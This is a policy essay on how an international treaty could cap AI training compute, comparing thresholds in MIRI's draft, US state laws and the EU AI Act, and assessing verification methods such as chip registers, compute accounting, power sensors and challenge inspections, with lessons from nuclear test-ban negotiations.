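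The treaty drafts differ even on how to count operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but labs now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a lab could argue that hardly any of its operations count. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the lab used, whichever is higher.

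### Counting chips or money

A rule based on chips can be applied without estimating what happened inside a training run. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they sit in one place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. The last condition covers owners who spread their chips over several addresses.

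A chip count only shows what an owner could do, so the chip rule also needs some way to check how the chips are used. Most large clusters spend much of their time answering users' questions, which MIRI's draft would allow. The chip rule also misses owners who train slowly on a small cluster.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than \$1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They compare frontier AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A company rule covers dangers that no model rule does, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff.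 It also needs updating less often, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

This approach has weaknesses that matter more in a treaty than in American law. A state laboratory publishes no accounts, and a government could divide one programme among five contractors, each below the limit. Labs that follow the leaders can also build their models cheaply. Epoch puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is about four million hours of work for an H100. At \$3 an hour, the run would cost about \$12 million. Moonshot's total spending is certainly much higher, because labs also pay for staff and failed experiments, but a developer could plausibly build a model like this on far less than \$1 billion a year.

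Ball and Ramakrishnan designed spending limits mainly to help the government and the public learn about the risks at the frontier, and the limits suit that purpose. A law with that aim can still work if it misses a small developer, but a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere could fail if it misses one capable of building it.

### Where laws and treaty drafts put the line

By August 2026 three US states had frontier safety laws, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). California passed the first, followed by New York and Illinois. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with revenue above \$500 million a year. New York amended its act to match. The revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties, along with any well-funded lab that has nothing to sell.

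| Rule | Line | What applies above it | Whom or what it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) | $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Regulation above the first, a ban above the second | 50 to 100 existing models were above $10^{24}$ by mid-2025 |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | No number; national AI safety institutes would set it | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Depends on the institutes |
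| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | Many academic projects |
| | $10^{23}$ FLOP of post-training | Ban | Large modifications of existing models |
| | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban | The same 50 to 100 models, if anyone trained them again |
| | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a monitored site | Clusters larger than a well-funded university lab's |
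| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risk | About 30 models by 2025 |
| California, and New York as amended | $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | Duty to publish a safety framework, among others | Probably fewer than ten firms |
| Sample trigger of Ball and Ramakrishnan | \$1 billion a year on research and development | Left open | Aimed at five to ten US firms |

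The count for $10^{24}$ comes from Scher and colleagues, and the count for $10^{25}$ comes from MIRI's *Summary*, which names GPT-4 as the first model to cross that line. The figure for California is an inference from how few companies have both the revenue and the compute. If Epoch's estimate is right, even GPT-5 fell short of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so California's line would not have covered one of the most capable models of 2025. OpenAI might still come under the law through another model.

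The laws in the table don't prohibit anyone from training a model. ARI complains that no existing law even requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The conditional treaty would go further by letting a national institute halt a project after an audit, but a lab that satisfied the auditors could keep scaling up. Only the 2023 compute cap and MIRI's draft set a fixed ceiling.

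Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals that fall in between. PauseAI, a campaign group, would regulate from $10^{25}$ FLOP. Another draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and would prohibit anyone, including that laboratory, from training above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory.

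The proposed treaty ceilings are all lower than the American thresholds because they serve a different purpose. American legislators wanted to cover frontier models. Critics of SB 1047 expected a fixed threshold to cover too many ordinary firms as compute got cheaper, which is a reason to raise it over time. Treaty drafters want to cover dangerous models, and they expect a fixed threshold to miss too many of them as methods improve, so they would lower it over time.

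The 2023 cap therefore provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a numerical threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Each review would reopen the bargain, so a state that signed because the rule was narrow would have to accept that it might later be broadened.

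### If only the leaders stopped

A treaty that bound only the most advanced labs would leave the developers just behind them unrestricted. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months and 7 points.

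Other measurements of the gap are similar. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, reports a range of three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It warns that standard tests give an incomplete picture because they use simple set-ups and leave out the software tools that models learn to work with in training. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The gap also depends on the skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

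It would be easy to conclude that a halt by the leaders would buy four months, but the lag measures something slightly different. It tells us how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A halt raises the question of how long the followers will need to reach where the leaders are now, and the two answers differ if progress is uneven. Moonshot's models went from 145.6 points in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap takes

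$$\frac{8}{1.1} \approx 7\ \text{months}$$

Seven months is a rough figure, because it comes from one company over less than half a year and the individual scores are uncertain by several points. Scher and colleagues similarly think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

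Restricting the largest labs might also slow the developers behind them, who learn a good deal from the leaders' papers, from their departing staff, and by training on the outputs of their models. Followers also find out which ideas are worth the money, while a leading developer has to pay for the failures as well. DeepSeek and others reproduced o1's approach within months of its release, and it must have helped to know that the approach worked.

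But most of this help would continue for a while after a halt. Followers could still question and copy the leaders' existing models unless the treaty withdrew them, so they could probably reach the frozen frontier at about their present speed. They should slow down after that. If they then progressed half as fast, each further 8 points would take well over a year instead of seven months. The slowdown might be smaller than that, because a follower outside the treaty would inherit the leaders' customers and some of their researchers and chips. Nobody has been able to measure these effects separately, because no group of leading labs has ever stopped for long while the rest continued.

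If a rule binds only named leaders, another developer will probably catch up in less than a year, though progress after that would be slower by an unknown amount. The rule therefore has to apply to anyone who crosses the line, as the first section argued. The line also has to be low enough to bind the followers, and $10^{25}$ FLOP is too high. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0 from five months earlier, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Under a cap at $10^{25}$, its developer could repeat the run with better methods as often as it liked.

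### Why MIRI's line is so low

MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP is just below the compute used to train those models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead and choose a cautious number. They expect models trained below the line with 2025 methods to be harmless, and they want to leave some room for methods to improve. They also want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a treaty has to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would mean much more intrusive checks.

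The separate limit on post-training, which is further training of a finished model, addresses models that people have already downloaded. No treaty can recall those copies, but a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP could stop their owners from greatly improving them.

The 16-chip limit follows from the ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a cheat runs the chips efficiently, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach the ceiling. If the treaty left clusters of 160 chips unmonitored, a hidden one could reach the ceiling in about ten weeks. With a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP and the same two-year margin, the treaty could ignore clusters of up to 1,600 chips, and most universities would never be inspected.

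These limits would affect developers far smaller than the largest labs. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so a laboratory with three servers in one building would come under the treaty. MIRI's summary says 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. The monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP is even lower in practice. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a model with one billion parameters crosses it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and renting the chips for that run might cost less than \$10,000. Before starting, the developer would still have to report all the training code and data, limit the run to methods on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on the premises.

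This would remove nearly all of the narrow rule's appeal. The treaty would now cover universities and small firms, and every state with a decent computer science department would have something to declare. Far more code and data would be exposed, although inspectors could not remove storage devices and would have to log their access. Inspectors would also have to find clusters that Scher and colleagues themselves expect to be hard to locate.

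MIRI's draft is much less restrictive for people who only use AI. They could keep running existing models in monitored datacentres, and owners of large datacentres would keep their property. Hobbyists rarely own \$500,000 worth of chips, and the technical body could make exceptions for medical systems or self-driving cars. The outright ban would still affect relatively few developers, but the monitoring below the ban's threshold would reach much more widely.

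Scher and colleagues mention a more gradual way to begin. States could declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller sites after that. Inspectors would start with the largest labs and gain experience there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give owners of smaller clusters advance notice and time to hide them. The treaty could also stop at 10,000 chips if governments lost interest, and it would then restrict only the largest labs and leave the followers free to train.

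### Does the treaty need a definition before talks begin?

Some critics say nobody can negotiate a ban on superintelligence until it is precisely defined. The essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a careful version of this complaint. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but some campaigners define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could apply that definition only after the outcome had occurred. The essay therefore recommends sharp thresholds on the steps that lead to the danger, and says nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors.

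Scher and colleagues at MIRI define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test. But their treaty also counts any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor has to prove only the number of FLOP. The 2023 compute cap has no such clause. It bans human-level AI, whatever the compute, and defines it as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Many people would disagree about whether existing models already meet that description.

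The definition could instead be based on tests for dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The abilities also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Supporters of early talks answer that negotiators usually start with a shared aim and work out the details during the talks. Governments open trade talks because they want more trade, long before they know which tariffs they will remove. On this view, the main risk is lacking a shared aim. Governments negotiating the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021 wanted different agreements and ended up with few firm commitments. Sceptics reply that preventing extinction is too general an aim to help, because every government shares it but would still want to know what it was giving up before sending a delegation.

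Nuclear history helps the supporters more than the lawyer's essay implies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. The 8-kilogram figure that inspectors use for plutonium is a working standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency and does not appear in the treaty. But everybody in 1968 could recognise a bomb, while nobody could be sure of recognising a superintelligence in time, so an AI treaty would probably need numerical thresholds, and a procedure for changing them, before states signed it, though they could start negotiating without them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is also about preventing superintelligence, similarly presents its text as an illustration whose parts might end up in several different treaties.

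The lack of a specific number does matter early for states that would join only because the rule was narrow. Ceilings of $10^{26}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP have the same aim, but only the higher one would leave these states' universities unrestricted.

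## How would an international body identify and check the largest projects?

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, to check that governments keep to whatever ceiling they choose. Its first tasks would resemble nuclear inspection. States would declare what they have, inspectors would count it, and the body would ask about anything that doesn't match. The work then gets harder, because the same chips can be used to answer users' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, and an inspector couldn't tell the difference by looking at them.

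### Who would run the body

The United States and China would run the international body together as the first members of its Executive Council. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could remove them early. It would also set the budget, which Council members would fund. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto a decision of the technical body.

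The staff would track chips, check how owners use them, monitor research and collect reports from national intelligence agencies. They would have to pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both governments would also run their own verification, since Scher and colleagues think each will want assurance based on its own analysis. The arrangement is fairly comfortable for those two countries, but other states would be opening their datacentres to a body they cannot outvote, and the inspectors' findings would go to Washington and Beijing.

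Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The deadlines are short, so that a worried state will wait for an answer before it acts alone:

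| Step | Time allowed in the draft |
|---|---|
| First register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before anyone moves AI chips | 14 days, and the body must approve the move |
| Reply to another party's complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| Access for a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the Council calls for one |
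| Emergency change to a threshold | Immediate, for 30 days |

### Declaring and counting the chips

The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers if they have them, and how they are connected. A state that wants to hide chips has 120 days to move them and will then leave them out of the register. The body therefore compares the register with records from factories and sellers. Under the draft, inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

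Suppose the records show that 500,000 chips went to a country and its register lists 440,000. The state has to account for the other 60,000, which may be in small clusters, resold abroad or scrapped. The Megaspeed case began with a similar gap, when Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips than had reportedly been imported. A state could falsely claim that missing chips were scrapped, so the draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the body certifies its destruction.

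Next, inspectors visit the sites. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, since it only requires people to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1% of the registered chips at a site are missing, checking 300 random entries has a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

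Chips might also report their own location, which would make a visit unnecessary. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. But the signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a capable state could extract the key and use it to reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart conclude that chips would first need better protection against tampering.

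### Reporting a run before it starts

The draft's controls on a monitored training run continue after the American and Chinese inspectors approve the run. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The developer may make only small changes that the body approved beforehand.

Since both inspectors must sign, either government can stop any sizeable run anywhere in the treaty area. A government could use this to delay a foreign competitor's harmless model. The competitor's government could complain to the Council, but the government blocking the run would have a veto there.

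Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a less demanding treaty that could let the United States and China keep developing AI, provided they declare runs above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of them. Each side would get warning of what the other is doing. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

### Accounting for the chips' time

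According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, inspectors have to establish four things to check that chips do only what their owner declared: the declared work is what the operator says it is, that work complies with the rules, the known datacentres have done no other work, and there are no hidden datacentres.

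Compute accounting deals with undeclared work at known sites. It starts from how much work the chips could have done and subtracts what the operator declared. Take a site with 10,000 H100s over 90 days, which is 2,160 hours. It has 21.6 million chip-hours available, and the operator accounts for them like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | 15.0 |
| Approved training runs | 3.0 |
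| Repairs and idle time | 2.6 |
| **Declared** | **20.6** |
| **Available** | **21.6** |
| **Unexplained** | **1.0** |

At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second for each chip, the unexplained time is worth

$$10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If the treaty's ceiling is $10^{24}$ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, the missing million hours are enough for a forbidden run, and inspectors should demand an explanation. If the ceiling is $10^{26}$ FLOP, they are enough for about a seventieth of such a run. Inspectors should also assume that a cheater uses the chips efficiently. With 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's top speed, as the draft assumes, the same hours would give about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

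A lower ceiling requires more accurate accounts. At the slower rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. That is 3% of the chip-hours available at this 10,000-chip site over 90 days, but only 0.3% at a site with 100,000 chips, where ordinary errors in the logs could easily hide it. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would use nearly a third of the larger site's time. The body also has to add up the unaccounted chip-hours across sites, because a state could take 1% from each. Over 90 days, the state would need about 320 sites of 10,000 chips to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP this way, but only four to reach $10^{24}$.

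Rented chips also require a record of each customer's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without needing to see the customer's data or code. A customer who splits a run among several companies would stay below every warning unless the companies or the international body combined their totals.

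An operator can also submit false accounts that still add up, by overstating the chip-hours its declared jobs used. It might report 15 million chip-hours for work that efficient code would finish in 14 million, and use the other million for undeclared training. To catch this, inspectors need to know how many chip-hours each declared job should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Inspectors also need independent evidence of what the chips did.

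### Checking what the chips did

The most direct check is for inspectors to choose some declared jobs at random, run them again and see whether the results match. They need a computer that both sides trust, because the operator will not put its code and model on a rival's machine. Running the same program twice on AI chips can produce slightly different results, for instance when the chips add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to tell these differences from signs of cheating.

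Sensors could help identify and check large projects without access to any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. That seems right for a site's electricity meter, but finer measurements of single chips contain much more information. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current about 200,000 times a second, collecting 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson used some of these recordings to train a statistical model to recognise permitted work and flag anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

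One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but 10,000 chips at that rate would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. One alarm is also too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large run needs many chips at once, but the experiment used only one chip, so it could not test this. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and the hidden training was not tuned to evade this detector.

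Kimpson also found a more worrying weakness. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and they soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal and raise no alarm. The inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, which requires some of the access that sensors were meant to avoid.

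Kimpson summarises two other 2026 tests, in which classifiers learned from labelled examples to distinguish AI training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. Detection fell for some disguises missing from the examples, to 43% in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their own detection rate back to at least 98% by adding another test, but a state could invent new disguises after inspectors finished testing.

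Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a datacentre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every connection between a datacentre and the outside world. It computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes but does not reveal what the message says. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching messages inside a secure facility, where a program checks them against the work the operator declared. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to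 27%.

The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not stop the run. It works only if inspectors can rule out any unmonitored cable or transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues have not built one yet, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Scher and Thiergart find a cruder method especially promising, limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to everything else. A slow connection can carry an answer to a user, which is a few thousand bytes of text. But training a model across groups requires exchanging corrections to all its parameters, which for 100 billion parameters at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes at a time. The limit needs only minor changes to existing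 equipment and no access to code. However, it is less effective against training methods that exchange corrections less often, and a single group of 128 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven and a half months, though it would need some 60 years to reach $10^{26}$. The method therefore suits a treaty with a high ceiling far better than it suits MIRI's.

MIRI goes further and suggests making chips that can run models but not train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but a determined state might manage to train on them anyway, so the designers would have to deliberately block training.

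If none of these checks gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable because all the chips are in known buildings. They compared eight treaty proposals and found more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones, although efforts to find hidden chips fail first as thresholds drop.

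### Leads and challenge inspections

To find hidden sites, the body would depend on informants and on national technical means, such as satellites. The draft bans retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that would keep them quiet, and has member states offer them asylum. It also forbids parties to hide sites from one another's satellites, in language borrowed from a 1972 treaty on missile defences. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, mainly to check the restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking those restrictions. None of this protects informants while they are still in the country that is cheating, and asylum does little for those who cannot leave.

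A credible lead can result in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and during that time foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting party must accept the inspectors. Leads need to be accurate because a country has to admit at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit. At that rate, inspecting a thousand false alarms from a satellite search of one country would take 50 years.

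The greater difficulty with MIRI's version is that the whole Council must approve the inspection, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, can each block one on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. A refusal would still give the other side some information, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat non-cooperation as a violation. But the Council also has to agree before it can declare a violation, so the formal procedure would end there, leaving the accuser with its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply.

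The inspection timetable is fast enough for large runs. Allowing five days for an explanation and one for access, inspectors could arrive in six days if the Council decides at once. A hidden cluster of 32,000 H100s needs 90 days for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so inspectors could get there well before the end. A cluster of 3,200 would pass MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in nine days, so inspectors would have to suspect the run almost as soon as it started to arrive in time.

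### Could inspectors start now?

| Method | State of readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras and seals | Works now | Owners must admit inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Work now | Nobody knows how many insiders would talk |
| Switching chips off | Works now | Stops permitted work too |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Nearly ready | Training methods that need less data flow |
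| Sensors on the power supply | Need development; small tests in 2026 | Disguised training, false alarms at scale |
| Hashing a site's traffic | Needs development; a design in 2026 | Both sides must trust the equipment |
| Re-running declared jobs | Needs development | Both sides must trust the computer |
| Chips that report their own location or work | Need development | Tampering and untrusted suppliers |
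| Proof of compliance across a whole treaty that reveals nothing else | Conjecture | Repeated answers reveal information |

The main technical studies seem to disagree about whether these methods would let governments verify a treaty today. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on datacentre computing are unverifiable at present but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they think verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon.

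Much of the gap comes from how much access each study expects governments to give inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, since an inspector in the building with a camera does not need a tamper-proof chip. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use the chips and that the checks must protect their secrets. So a treaty could start now if governments accepted intrusive inspections; otherwise it would have to wait for better equipment. The five years also count from the start of a serious effort, and a probe on one chip and a design on paper are early steps.

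The studies also differ about hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the networks between them, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could not rule out that a new security feature was also a means of spying. A separate device can be much simpler, and the two sides could make it together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work, while designing new chips and replacing the old ones would take years.

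Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, including the three that rely on people, could verify compliance without the others if fully implemented. They admit that nobody knows how effective those three would be. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable to be the only way of verifying an agreement, but value them as a parallel check that governments could set up quickly. Their view seems safer for a treaty meant to stop every violation, because a small, loyal team might never produce a whistleblower.

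The six-layer study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Its fairly hopeful conclusion therefore supports a treaty on the largest labs much more than it supports MIRI's limit of 16 chips.

### Does inspection give away too many secrets?

Governments have a good reason to refuse intrusive inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses for it to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much else. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes,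 but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the severity of the problem depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a weapon from a civilian product, and how closely the two are integrated. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. Daley places AI datacentres between these cases. The building is conspicuous, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. An inspector who measures a training run could also learn how quickly the state can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading lab organises its work.

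Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, even though it should also help, as many supporters of a treaty assume. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run in a lab's records is also better at extracting secrets from them. Even bare statements that a lab has complied might, over time, reveal the timing of its experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite pictures and hiring data. The rival can also store the records and analyse them years later with better systems. A state that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

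The argument is easier to assess with two quantities. Let $a_{\min}$ be the least access that would convince the inspecting state and $a_{\max}$ the most that the inspected state will tolerate. They can agree only if

$$a_{\min} \leq a_{\max}$$

Better analysis lowers $a_{\min}$, because less data is enough to reveal cheating. It also lowers $a_{\max}$, because the same data gives away more. If $a_{\max}$ falls faster, the room for agreement shrinks. Daley shows how this could happen but gives no evidence about which falls faster, and the answer probably depends on the kind of data. Politics also affects $a_{\min}$. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politicians decided how much doubt was acceptable, although instruments could reduce that doubt. Opponents of a test ban treated every conceivable way of hiding an explosion as a reason to reject the ban.

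The usual proposal is to design checks that reveal only whether a party kept the rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for which experts developed a detector that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the site. The paper says that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is less of a problem for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, because inspectors would need to measure only compute.

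Harack and colleagues propose a general method based on a neutral datacentre, which the parties would build and guard together. The operator's site produces hashes of its data and code as it works. The operator later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral site. There, a program approved by both sides confirms that the originals match the hashes, checks whether the work followed the rules, and releases only the result. Some leading AI chips already have the necessary confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip is using it. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and no such neutral datacentre exists.

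Daley argues that the inspected state should be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Recent research on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he regards filterability across a whole treaty, against a hostile state, as conjecture. He would also have experts from both sides test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, so that any demand for more access has to be based on a measured weakness. Scientists spent two decades on such tests for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds.

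States can also protect secrets in less technical ways. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, although a military datacentre is a likely place to hide a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. Governments could also delay the checks until the information was out of date, but inspectors might then discover a run only after it had finished.

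A high ceiling would also reduce how much access inspectors need. Fairly coarse records might reveal a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, even at a very large site. Inspectors would probably need job-by-job logs to find a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP there, and such logs are the kind of record that labs most want to keep from their rivals.

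## What do earlier treaties show about limiting only what can be checked?

An AI treaty is easier to check if its limit is set high. Governments have made similar choices before, limiting only the large, visible part of an activity where inspecting all of it would have been too intrusive. They did this twice with nuclear testing, the second time with a numerical threshold much like those in the AI proposals.

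### Nuclear tests

Designers need tests to find out whether a new nuclear weapon works, so a ban on all testing would have slowed the arms race. Instruments in other countries could detect explosions in the air, but the United States wanted the yearly inspections described earlier to check for underground ones.

The United States and the Soviet Union were much further apart on inspections before their dispute narrowed to three or seven. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the inspectors would be spies. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had already lowered its request from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven.

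The practical difference between three and seven inspections depended on how many tests a cheat needed. If seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous events a year and inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a 3% chance of a visit with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. For a series of ten tests, the chance of at least one visit would be about 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Inspectors could do better than random selection because, as Kennedy noted, an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes is highly suspicious. Either quota was a much better deterrent to a testing programme than to a single test.

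Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought geography might break the deadlock. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting 15 visits over five years anywhere in the country, plus ten in the Kuriles only. General visits would average three a year, as Khrushchev had offered, but Wiesner's yearly limits would allow up to seven visits in a single year, counting both kinds.

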